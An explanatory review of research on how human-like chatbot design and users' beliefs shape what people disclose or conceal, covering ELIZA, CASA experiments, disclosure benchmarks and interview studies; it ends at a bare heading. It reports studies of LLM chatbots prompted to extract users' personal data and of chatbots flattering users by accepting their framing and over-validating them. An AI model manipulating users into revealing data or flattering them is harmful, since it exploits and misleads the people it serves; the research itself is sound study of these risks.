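# How Human-Like Chatbots Change What People Reveal and Conceal

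## What makes a chatbot human-like, and why might that change what people tell it?

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue in ordinary language, and a chatbot is a conversational agent that works in text. Some are built to ask people about themselves. *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance on socially desirable responding* (Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues, 2018) lists agents that conducted medical interviews, offered therapy for depression and questioned people to detect fraud. The usefulness of these systems depends on the answers people give, and people adjust their answers depending on who is asking.

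Take a patient whose clinic has a chatbot collect her history before an appointment. It begins with small talk and asks what she likes to do outdoors. She types that she swims. One version of the bot replies "What else do you enjoy doing?", as it would have if she had typed "hiking" or "nothing". Another version remarks that water sports are fun and asks how often she goes. Then both versions put the same question in the same words: how many alcoholic drinks does she have in a typical week? The true answer is ten. She might be readier to give it to the bot that seemed to listen. She might also be less ready, for the same reason. (Schuetzler and colleagues, whose small talk this example borrows, ran the comparison in a laboratory with college students.)

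### Features of the system, beliefs of the user

The two bots differ in conversational skill, which is how well an agent imitates human conversation, above all by seeming to understand what the user said. Specifically, they differ in conversational relevance, or how well their replies fit the user's last message. Schuetzler and colleagues give the example of a bot that asks for a favourite film. If the user names *Saving Private Ryan*, a relevant bot replies that it doesn't watch many war movies, while a bot without relevance calls every film a nice movie. Neither reply requires knowledge of cinema, because a bot can produce the relevant one by matching the title to a prepared response.

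Conversational skill is one part of anthropomorphic design, which covers any feature that makes an agent seem human, such as a name, a face, a voice, the word "I", emotional language or a life story. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cues that designers introduce deliberately. That is a little narrow for chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text to generate their own replies, because human-like output can also be a by-product of training. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) collects cases in which such systems produced claims to have tried pizza or fallen in love. A patient who reads such a claim cannot tell whether a designer wrote it or training produced it.

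What people are told about a chatbot can change how much of a mind they think it has, even if the chatbot itself stays the same. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Everyone then rated how far LLMs possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. Ratings from those who saw the machine or tool video were about the same as those from people who saw no video. A second study with 604 people, nine months later, found the same pattern.

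People can also believe different things about a chatbot's mind. Freire and colleagues distinguish attributing agency (planning, self-control, communication) from attributing experience (feeling, pain, pleasure). The difference could affect disclosure, because a patient might believe a chatbot has enough agency to record and assess her answer without believing that it feels anything about her.

### ELIZA and the polite computer user

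People have also treated programs as listeners, while knowing that they are not, for as long as chatbots have existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first well-known chatbot between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the whole mechanism in *ELIZA*, partly in the hope that readers would stop being impressed by it. The program scans a sentence for keywords, each of which is linked to templates. One template matches "It seems that you hate me" by finding "you", then any run of words, then "me". The program inserts the words between them into a stock reply, producing "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle any other verb the same way. If it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation.

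Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, and that it preserves their "sense of being heard and understood". ELIZA's replies could therefore be crudely relevant to the conversation even though the program understood nothing.

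According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, the students and colleagues whom Weizenbaum invited to try ELIZA began to confess problems in their lives and relationships, and they still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained how the program worked. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months, insisted that he leave the room while she used it. Later writers call this tendency to read understanding into a program the ELIZA effect. The story is an anecdote, though, and an ambiguous one. The secretary wanted privacy from Weizenbaum, and she may have felt at ease with the program either because it seemed to understand her or because it could not form an opinion of her.

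In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran controlled experiments on how people treat computers. Nass described the best known one in Communications of the ACM in 2004. A computer tutored each participant, tested them, and then praised its own tutoring. Participants then rated the tutoring on 21 items. A third of the participants did so on the same computer, a third on another computer across the room, and a third on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it clearly higher, much as people do when a teacher asks them in person how the lesson went. The participants were expert computer users, and they firmly denied being polite to a machine. Nass's group used the phrase "computers are social actors" for the general idea that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to each other.

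The denials matter for the theory. Nass and his colleague Youngme Moon attributed their participants' behaviour to mindlessness rather than anthropomorphism, a word they reserved for a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", as Lombard and Xu (2021) recount in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*. In Nass and Moon's account, enough social cues trigger a habit, and no belief is needed. Lombard and Xu think both processes occur, the mindless one mostly when the cues are strong. If Nass and Moon are right, asking the patient whether she thinks the clinic's bot has feelings will not reveal whether she is managing the impression she makes on it.

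The politeness result matters for honesty because a flattering review is a small untruth told for the listener's benefit. But the result has not held up well on desktop computers, where it was first found. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated a text-only version of the experiment with 132 participants. In the original, with ten people in each condition, the same-computer group averaged 5.6 on a ten-point index and the other-computer group 4.5. Heyselaar's two groups both averaged 5.7. She favors novelty as the explanation, since a computer that talked about its own performance was strange in 1994 and is not now. If so, today's chatbots may also lose the effect. She also concedes that people now think all computers are connected, so her participants may have been polite to both machines.

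A desktop tutor that never says "I" is in any case a poor stand-in for a current chatbot. Nass's list of probable triggers for social behaviour included language, voice, a face, emotion, replies that depend on what came before, apparent attention to the user, and a role that humans usually fill. A clinic's LLM chatbot can have most of these, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts for that reason that the effect will apply to such systems. The prediction is sensible, but given Heyselaar's result, researchers need to test it on each new kind of system. It is also unclear which cues matter most. Lombard and Xu rank a face and a human-sounding voice above language, but hold that responsiveness alone can be enough.

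### The sense that someone is there

Most researchers in this field think that a chatbot's features affect users' behaviour through social presence, the user's sense of being in contact with someone. John Short and colleagues introduced the idea in 1976 to compare communication media. They gave it two components, intimacy (the feeling of connectedness) and immediacy (the psychological distance between the parties). They regarded social presence as a quality of the medium, so a channel carrying voices and facial expressions would have more of it than one carrying text.

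Later work weakened the link between the medium and social presence. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) contrasts the medium-centred view with the communication researcher Joseph Walther's argument that people adapt to a sparse channel and, given more time, can become as close over text as in person. The review, which covers 152 studies, also gives some idea of what increases social presence. Of the fifteen findings it lists on interactivity, thirteen show more presence with more interactive systems and two show no difference. Three comparisons of more and less photographically realistic images found no difference in presence. Many of these studies concerned people meeting through virtual reality or websites, so they apply only loosely to chatbots, but they make it plausible that a text box with well-fitted replies could feel more like company than a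 well-rendered animated face with stock replies.

### What the patient can hold back

Self-disclosure means sharing information about oneself. The social penetration theory, published by the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor in 1973, describes how relationships move from shallow exchanges to intimate ones. It divides self-disclosure into breadth, the range of topics a person covers, and depth, how private the information is. Breadth usually grows before depth, so the patient may chat to the bot about swimming, her job and her sleep without mentioning that she drinks alone.

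She has several ways of not mentioning it, and they leave different traces in the clinic's record.

| Response | What the patient does | What the record then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Skips the question | A visible gap |
| Omission | Mentions wine with dinner, leaves out the spirits | A true but misleading answer |
| Socially desirable responding | Shades ten drinks down to "about six" | A wrong number, shifted towards what others approve of |
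| Lying | Types "I don't drink", knowing it is false, so that the reader will believe it | A false statement |

A person who misstates a number slightly may be lying knowingly or may half believe it. The term "socially desirable responding" covers both cases because it describes only the direction of the error. Krumpal (2011), in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, notes that people underreport what others frown on and overreport what others admire. What counts as admirable also depends on the listener. Schuetzler and colleagues point out that an underage drinker may exaggerate their drinking to a friend and play it down to a parent.

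Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and largely situational. It depends on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report and on how the questions are asked. This suggests that such distortions don't come only from fixed traits of character, and that a chatbot's design can matter because its manner is part of the situation.

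This research is mainly about users deceiving the chatbot or whoever reads the transcript. Deception by the chatbot is a separate concern, and a prominent one for Peter, Riemer and West. They use the term "anthropomorphic conversational agents" for LLM-based systems that people can barely distinguish from humans.

### Two opposed predictions

Schuetzler and colleagues describe two ways social presence could affect the patient's answer. One is by building trust. A bot that follows what she says seems attentive, so she becomes more comfortable and tells it more. There is evidence for this link, but it is somewhat remote from a patient admitting to ten drinks a week. Oh and colleagues cite work linking a shopping website's social presence to greater trust and a stronger intention to buy.

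A human-like chatbot may also make people worry about being judged. A reply that fits a person's message suggests that the bot has understood it and so could presumably disapprove of it. People give less flattering answers about themselves to a computer questionnaire than to a human interviewer, and Schuetzler and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a face to a survey made the answers more socially desirable. They also mention the confessional and the psychoanalyst's couch, both of which hide the listener's face. A plain form has the advantage that nobody seems to be there, and a chatbot that converses well may lose that advantage. For interviews on sensitive subjects, Schuetzler and colleagues predicted that worry about judgement would have the stronger effect.

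The two mechanisms are compatible. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (conversational user interfaces, or conversational agents), follows Altman and Taylor in treating disclosure as a weighing of risks against benefits, and acknowledges that studies of social presence conflict. A more human-like bot could increase both the benefit of being understood and the risk of being judged for the same patient at the same time. The predictions conflict only about which effect is stronger.

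To test whether a human-like agent encourages trust or raises fear of judgement, an experimenter can randomly assign people to a more or a less human-like agent, ask both groups the same questions and compare the answers. If people who would rather not admit to drinking report more drinks on average to the human-like agent, the result supports trust. If they report fewer, it supports judgement, more strongly if the gap doesn't appear for a harmless topic such as servings of vegetables. Ratings of how trustworthy or judgemental the agent seemed would help to show that the proposed mechanism produced the gap. A result of no difference is harder to interpret, because trust and judgement may have cancelled out, or participants may never have felt any presence. People might also give the human-like agent longer answers across more topics but reveal less that is private, in which case the word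 count would support trust and the number of drinks reported would support judgement.

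## How can anyone measure what people hide from a chatbot?

If the patient tells the clinic's chatbot that she has "about six" drinks a week, her record looks the same as that of someone who really has six. A researcher would have to count her drinks for weeks to tell the two apart, and hardly anyone does this. Schuetzler and colleagues had no such observations of the students who talked to their scripted bots. They relied on random assignment instead, as earlier researchers on socially desirable responding had.

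### What a gap between groups reveals

Suppose the clinic tosses a coin for each of 400 patients to decide whether they talk to a plain bot or a friendly one, and 200 end up with each. The toss has nothing to do with how much anyone drinks, so the two groups should drink about the same amount on average. Patients report an average of 6 drinks a week to the plain bot and 4.5 to the friendly one. If both groups drink the same amount, the gap of 1.5 drinks must come from differences in reporting.

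Each group's average report (R) is its true average (T) plus its average reporting error (E), so:

R(plain) − R(friendly) = [T(plain) − T(friendly)] + [E(plain) − E(friendly)]

Random assignment brings the first bracket close to zero, though rarely exactly to zero. If individual reports have a standard deviation of 6 drinks, chance typically shifts the gap between two groups of 200 by about 0.6 drinks, so a gap of 1.5 is hard to attribute to chance. With groups of 50, the typical shift is 1.2 drinks, and the same gap would be weak evidence.

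The experiment therefore recovers the difference between the two errors, but neither error by itself. At least three different situations would give the clinic the same results:

| True average in both groups | Error with the plain bot | Error with the friendly bot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 drinks | None | 1.5 too few |
| 8 drinks | 2 too few | 3.5 too few |
| 4.5 drinks | 1.5 too many | None |

Researchers usually favour the first two rows because they assume that people under-report their drinking. That assumption is reasonable for adults at a clinic but less reliable for the students in the experiment by Schuetzler and colleagues, whose average age was 20.8. Many were under the American drinking age of 21 and may have had reason to exaggerate. Schuetzler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the students who reported more drinking were exaggerating, reporting accurately or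 still under-reporting.

Group averages also don't identify who lied. The friendly bot's patients might each have underreported by an extra drink and a half, or a quarter of them might have underreported by an extra six. The clinic could correct for the first pattern by adding the drinks back to each answer, but the second would hide the heavy drinkers it most needs to find. Comparing the full distribution of answers helps somewhat, because the second pattern leaves fewer high reports, but it still doesn't identify any individual.

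The method also needs a question that people mind answering. To find one, Schuetzler and colleagues asked 138 other students to rate, from 1 to 6, how comfortable they would feel answering various questions truthfully. Questions about diet and exercise averaged 5.16 and questions about drinking 4.67. The difference is statistically reliable, but both scores are near the comfortable end, so the experiment may understate what happens with more sensitive subjects, such as sexual history.

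### What to count

The answer to a question about drinks is a number, but most disclosure to chatbots is free text, so researchers have to decide what in it to measure.

The easiest approach is to ask people how much they would be willing to reveal. In *Designing Mental Health Chatbots*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, Shan (2025) did this with 94 participants and a rule-based chatbot. After each of the bot's five prompts, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to disclose information on a topic such as their worst fears or personal habits. The topics came from the Self-Disclosure Index, a psychological scale. The program then displayed a ready-made user reply that matched the rating. Participants played a stressed student in a fictional scenario, and Shan told them not to share real personal details.

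This protected the participants, but it also meant they had nothing at stake. A person may be willing to disclose an imaginary student's fears but not their own. Even when asked about their own lives, people can only predict what they would disclose. Researchers can instead ask people after a real conversation to rate how much they revealed on each topic, but the ratings depend on people's memory and honesty.

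Human coders don't rely on the forecast, because they work from what people actually typed. Shan describes a common coding scheme with three levels of increasing depth: facts, thoughts and opinions, and feelings. "I had ten drinks last week" would count as a fact, "I think I drink too much" as a thought, and "I'm ashamed of how much I drink" as a feeling. This ordering is awkward for a clinic, because only the shallowest sentence includes the number of drinks. Coders also can't distinguish a real confession from an invented one. The communication researchers Wheeless and Grotz, whose model Shan also recounts, treat honesty as a separate dimension of disclosure from amount and depth, and a transcript alone gives little evidence of honesty.

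Coding by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use software to count personal facts. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 502 people to 12 LLM chatbots, most of them instructed to draw out personal data. The researchers then used NuExtract, a language model built to turn free text into structured records, to search the dialogues for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers. Each participant's score was the number of items it found.

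This measure counts all facts equally. A participant who mentions a hobby, a home country and a job title scores three, and one who mentions only an addiction scores one. Age, hobbies and country were the most common disclosures, so the totals mostly reflect fairly ordinary information. A false name can also raise the score as much as a real one.

### How well the counts and the confessions held up

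Zhan and colleagues checked the extraction model against a human. One author coded 60 dialogues, containing 1,612 turns, using the same categories. The model's agreement with this author had a Cohen's kappa of 0.818, compared with 0.32 for Microsoft Presidio, a tool from before LLMs.

Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If p(o) is the observed rate of agreement and p(e) is the rate expected by chance, then:

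kappa = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

If two coders each mark 10 of 100 messages as containing a personal fact and agree on 90 of the messages, their raw agreement is 90%. Because personal facts are rare here, two people marking messages at random at the same rate would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The extraction model's kappa was 0.818, about four fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

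That is good enough for many purposes, though the older tool's score is a reason to be wary of counts that rely on such software. But kappa compares the model with a single coder, who may also have made mistakes, and it doesn't show where the disagreements fell. Zhan and colleagues point out that they used the counts only to compare chatbots, so an absolute error matters less. That holds as long as the errors are spread evenly across the chatbots. If the model missed more facts in long emotional stories than in short answers to direct questions, the counts would be biased in favour of chatbots that asked direct questions.

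The larger problem is that the details people typed may be made up, even if they are counted accurately. Zhan and colleagues therefore asked participants afterwards whether they had given the chatbot fake data, and checked their answers against records from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online research and holds their age, gender, country of residence, ethnicity, and employment and student status. The researchers sampled 70 people who said they had given fake data and 70 who said they had given real data, and looked in their dialogues for details they could compare with those records. They also counted obvious fakes, such as a request to be called "Mr. T".

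| What participants said afterwards | Sampled | Checkable | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I gave fake data" | 70 | 41 | 40 |
| "I gave real data" | 70 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 140 | 61 | 57 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude from the total, 93%, that participants reported honestly on their own behaviour. But that total combines two groups. Of the 41 people who admitted to faking, 40 had done so, which is unsurprising because people have little reason to make up such an admission. Claims of honesty are a harder test, and 17 of the 20 people who made them had been honest. With so few cases, the true rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

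The people who could be checked may also be unrepresentative. Researchers could check only those who mentioned a detail that Prolific also held or who faked something blatantly. This left out 79 of the 140 people, including 50 of the 70 who claimed to have been honest. Those who avoided demographic details may have been more guarded in general. The checks also covered relatively harmless facts, so a participant could give her real age and country, lie about her depression and still count as confirmed. Prolific's records themselves came from the participants, so a mismatch can mean that the record is outdated.

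Still, this is a rare case of researchers comparing what people told a chatbot with anything outside the conversation. Most of the verified fakers had talked to the two types of chatbot that collected the most items. Ranking chatbots by how many items they collect would therefore count false answers in some chatbots' favor. If patients consented, the clinic could run a stronger test by comparing their answers with blood tests or prescription records, although such records exist for only some of the things people hide.

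### Measuring what the chatbot does

So far the chatbot has been treated as a fixed condition to which researchers assign people. That is accurate for a scripted bot, whose designers know every line it can produce, but an LLM's instructions don't fully determine its replies. Zhan and colleagues told one group of chatbots simply to ask for personal data, yet these chatbots dealt with the user's request first in 54.1% of their dialogues. To know which feature of an LLM affected people's answers, researchers need to measure both the LLM's behaviour and the users'.

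Three benchmarks (standard sets of tests) cover chatbot behaviours that could plausibly affect what people disclose. In each, researchers send prompts to a chatbot and have other LLMs, called judge models, label most or all of the replies.

AnthroBench measures how human-like a chatbot's behaviour is. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) listed 14 behaviours, including claims to have a body or feelings, expressions of empathy and use of the word "I". An LLM playing the user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. Three judge models then voted on whether each behaviour was present, except for pronoun use, which was counted directly. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-question test would often have missed them.

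Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether these behaviours affect real people. They had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, participants rated the version with many behaviours 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the version with few 3.25. This is good evidence that the benchmark captures something people notice. But the two versions were deliberately far apart, so the result doesn't show that people would notice a small difference in score between two ordinary chatbots. The researchers also measured how participants perceived the chatbot, not what they disclosed to it, so the link between the two is untested.

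*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) measures how chatbots respond to users who treat them as companions. The researchers derived a list of behaviours from 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotionally significant relationships with chatbots, then had three LLMs write 368 prompts reflecting those behaviours. A typical prompt thanks the chatbot for being the only one who truly understands the user. A single judge model scored each reply for traits that reinforce companionship, such as flattery or encouraging the user to keep talking, and for traits that maintain boundaries, such as recommending human contact. All four tested models showed more companionship-reinforcing traits than boundary-maintaining ones. These labels need care in a medical setting, because *INTIMA* can count a follow-up question as a way of retaining the user, while a doctor would consider it part of taking a history.

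ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, or excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain. This matters for concealment because if the patient says she is "just a social drinker" and the chatbot accepts the description, she has no need to explain the ten drinks. In *Social Sycophancy*, an early version of the work, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with human replies. The LLMs accepted the user's framing in 90% of cases and offered emotional validation in 76%, compared with 60% and 22% for the humans. Agreement between the judge model and the majority view of three human annotators had a kappa of at least 0.65 for every behaviour. The later conference version, *ELEPHANT*, covers 11 models.

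Such scores may not describe the chatbots that people use. Researchers usually reach a model through an interface for software developers, while the public uses a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested both types of access on ELEPHANT's four current measures: validation, indirectness, acceptance of framing, and telling both sides of a conflict that they are in the right. Across these measures, ChatGPT's replies were sycophantic 63.6% of the time through the developer interface and 81.6% through the website. DeepSeek's rate of siding with both parties fell from 82.3% through the developer interface to 43% through the website. These differences are large enough that researchers who want to explain how people behave with a consumer product should test that product.

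### The same message after a different history

None of the three benchmarks controls for how much the user has already revealed. In natural conversations, people who confide something painful have often been confiding for a while, so it is difficult to tell whether the chatbot is responding to the latest message or to everything before it. To separate the two, Kwok, Ning and colleagues introduced Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation (TraDE) in *Beyond Small Talk* (October 2026). The method holds the current disclosure fixed and varies what came before.

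The method grades messages by depth, following Altman and Taylor's theory. The examples below paraphrase messages from one simulated user, a product designer:

| Level | What the user reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D1, public | Facts anyone might know | She is looking at sketches for a new device |
| D2, preferences and self-information | Tastes, habits, characteristics | She loves handling prototypes |
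| D3, personal meaning | Experiences or values that matter to her | She wants a promotion but isn't sure why |
| D4, emotional vulnerability | Feelings that expose her | Her chest tightens before she sends her work, and she feels like a fraud |

Another level, D0, covers small talk with no disclosure. To grade a message, a judge model rates its informational, cognitive and emotional content separately as absent, low or high. Two or more high ratings make the message a D4, and exactly one makes it a D3.

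An LLM simulates all the users in TraDE, playing characters who combine one of six topics, such as career or family, with one of seven vulnerabilities, such as a fear of abandonment. Each combination appears in three conversations, giving 126 conversations for each pairing of chatbot and depth sequence. If a message misses its intended depth, the program tries again, up to 12 times. Overall, 93.2% of messages matched their intended depth, but only 76.2% did at D3, so the boundaries around that level are blurred.

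The central experiment compares pairs of histories that end at the same depth. In one pair, the user either works up gradually to D4 or stays there throughout. In the other, the user either comes down gradually to D1 or stays there throughout. Kwok and colleagues then add the same test messages to both histories in each pair and score the chatbot's replies on 26 measures from the three benchmarks. Using all 26 measures with four chatbots, four depths of test message and two pairs of histories gives 832 comparisons. Of these, 119 (14.3%) showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

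Conversation history therefore had some effect, but for most measures, most comparisons showed no detectable difference. It most often affected whether the chatbot accepted the user's framing, which differed in 18 of 32 comparisons. In one example, the user says she has been concentrating on work and climbing. After a gradual history, the model Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage her energy. After a history that was deep from the start, it called the same explanation a "shield" against her real feelings.

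The effects also outlast the disclosure. In simulations by Kwok and colleagues, users built up to D4 and then returned to shallow conversation for four turns. Of 38 differences from an entirely shallow conversation, 30 were still detectable at the end, and the median effect was 58% of its original size. One user who had mentioned panic attacks later said only that he needed to find the instructions for a project, and GPT-5.6 Sol advised him to stop if the search set off another attack.

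It is less clear which part of the history is responsible. Changing only the deepest point of the conversation, or only the order of the disclosures, made little difference. When depth and the number of turns spent at that depth changed together, 85 of 416 comparisons (20.4%) differed. This suggests that accumulated exposure is responsible, but Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate depth, duration and recency. Another weakness is that the three judge models were also three of the four chatbots tested, so to some extent the models were judging their own responses.

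To compare the models with people, the researchers searched a collection of real emotional-support conversations for stretches where the help-seeker's disclosures followed a similar path. All eight models in this comparison showed more empathy and validation than the human supporters. When disclosure deepened, three of the eight also differed from the humans in how their acceptance of the user's framing changed over the conversation, and all eight did when disclosure receded. The conversations matched in depth of disclosure but not in content, so some of these differences may come from what people were talking about.

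Simulated users disclose what their script requires, in as much depth as it requires. They can't become embarrassed by a reply and hold something back, so TraDE measures how chatbots respond to disclosure and provides no evidence about concealment. But its results complicate experiments with real people. If an LLM's replies depend on what the patient has already said, two patients randomly assigned to the same chatbot may soon receive noticeably different replies. If one patient receives more validation and also reveals more, the validation may have encouraged her, or her openness may have prompted the validation. Random assignment shows only the effect of what the experimenter assigned, which is usually the chatbot's initial instructions. To learn what a particular kind of reply does in the middle of a conversation, researchers would have to randomise the reply itself.

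## Do people reveal more when they believe they are talking to a machine?

Randomising what people believe about their conversation partner is easier than randomising a chatbot's replies mid-conversation, because the experimenter only has to change the introduction. The clinic could tell half its patients that a program is asking the questions and the other half that a nurse is typing them, then give everyone the same questions and replies.

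Most comparisons between people and machines change much more than what participants believe they are talking to. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, had people answer questions from a man, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. In the largest of their three experiments, 61 participants rated how much they had disclosed at 3.63 out of 7 with the man, 3.26 with the robot and 2.98 with the speaker. The man had a human face, voice and posture as well as a human mind, so any of these could explain why participants reported disclosing more to him. Comparing a chatbot with a face-to-face interview or a survey, as Schuetzler and colleagues also did for drinking, has the same problem.

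### A stranger in the next room

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) gave participants the same conversation partner but varied what they were told about it. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken health interview with SimSensei, an animated character that nodded, smiled and offered sympathy. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with happier subjects.

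The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would choose its lines. Whatever participants were told, a hidden person chose the lines in some sessions (a Wizard of Oz setup) and software chose them in the rest. Some participants in each group were therefore wrong about whether a person was listening. The person and the software chose from the same library of prepared questions and responses, so neither version resembled an LLM.

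Varying what people were told about the operator independently of who or what was actually operating the system separates the effect of their belief from the effect of the operator's behaviour. If the software's mistakes made people guarded, the real operator would affect how much they revealed, whatever they had been told. If they were guarded because they thought a person was listening, only what they had been told would make a difference.

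After the interview, participants rated how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement, which Gratch and colleagues used as their measure of fear of self-disclosure. They also completed a standard questionnaire on impression management, the effort to look good to others, and rated how usable the system was. The average scores were:

| Measure | Told "computer" | Told "human" | Really a computer | Really a human |
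|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of self-disclosure | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Usability | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid (p = 0.03; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time). They also scored lower on impression management, though this difference was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05). Whether a human or a computer actually ran the system had no detectable effect on either measure. It did affect usability (p = 0.003), probably because the automated version made more errors, but those errors didn't make participants noticeably more guarded.

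The effects of belief were modest. Gratch and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.37 standard deviations for impression management and 0.75 for fear, but the figure for fear doesn't fit their other statistics. For two groups of similar size, the effect size is roughly 2 × √(F / df), where F is the test statistic and df is slightly smaller than the sample size. For fear, that gives 2 × √(4.90 / 130), or about 0.39. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person from the "computer" group would be less afraid than a randomly chosen person from the "human" group about 61% of the time.

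These averages exclude many participants. The researchers discarded 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had learned which story the participant had heard. They also dropped anyone who, when asked afterwards, contradicted the story. Since 154 people remained, about 64 must have failed that check, more than a quarter of the sample. The researchers then discarded nine more sessions because the software had failed. Dropping people who didn't believe the story makes sense in a study of belief, but it weakens random assignment's guarantee that the groups are comparable. People who doubt that a human controls an animated character may differ from people who doubt that it runs on its own.

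A companion article led by Gale Lucas, apparently about the same sessions, added evidence that did not rely on participants' own ratings. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), human coders and facial-expression software both found that people who believed the interviewer was automated were more open, including in showing sadness. Facial expressions are harder to control than questionnaire answers, so this strengthens the case. But willingness to disclose is different from disclosure, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of disclosure. The university's news site, USC Today, overstated the evidence in reporting that people "were more honest about their symptoms", since nobody had checked the symptoms.

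### A partner who answers back

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) examines how friendships begin. The 492 participants, students in Germany aged 18 to 35, used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering personal questions. Participants answered each question before reading their partner's answer.

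Participants had no live partner. The researchers had collected the answers in advance, some from real students and some from Google's PaLM 2, an LLM they had asked to invent six students and answer as them. Random delays made the exchange look live. Using prepared answers let the researchers control exactly what participants read, but it meant that no partner could respond to anything a participant said.

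In the first experiment, all participants believed that their partner was human. After "deep talk" about subjects such as a most treasured memory, they rated their closeness to the partner at 4.48 on a nine-point scale when the LLM had written the answers and 3.85 when a student had. After small talk, ratings were slightly higher for the students, but the difference could easily have been chance. Kleinert and colleagues measured self-disclosure by using software to count words about the self, emotions and other people. The LLM's deep-talk answers contained more of these words than the students' answers did, and participants who read the LLM's answers used slightly more of them too.

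The second experiment used only deep talk and varied whether the partner was labelled an AI or a human. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to it (3.72) than those who believed they were talking to a human (4.17), a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also wrote less, averaging 182 words against 198. But the two groups' self-disclosure scores were nearly identical (34.14 with the AI label and 34.05 with the human label).

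Kleinert and colleagues also state in their title that AI does better "only when labelled as human". Their averages fit that claim, since they imply a closeness of about 3.7 for both sets of answers under an AI label. But their test of whether the label changed the LLM's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so the study does not establish the claim, and the LLM may have kept some of its advantage when labelled as AI. Closeness to a partner labelled as AI still rose by about one point over the conversation, compared with 1.2 points for a partner labelled as human.

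A human label also increased disclosure in a much smaller experiment, described in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025). Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script, with questions about health, work, social life and personal goals. They introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found Sam more comforting. However, they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions in their answers to it.

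Most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban takes this to mean that the introduction changed people's behaviour without deceiving them, which would fit Nass and Moon's account of social habits that don't depend on belief. The participants' suspicion also means that Warren-Smith's team estimated the effect of a name and a job title, whereas Gratch and colleagues estimated the effect of a belief, because they removed people who didn't believe the story.

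Another explanation is that participants tried to do what they thought the researchers expected, which Dolan mentions as a possible influence. Everyone met both Sam and D12, so the contrast was hard to miss. The sample is also very small, and Laban describes the effects as undramatic. Even when each person serves as their own comparison, a study of 22 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. If the true effects are smaller than that, a study of this size will tend to detect them only when chance has exaggerated them.

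### An average close to zero

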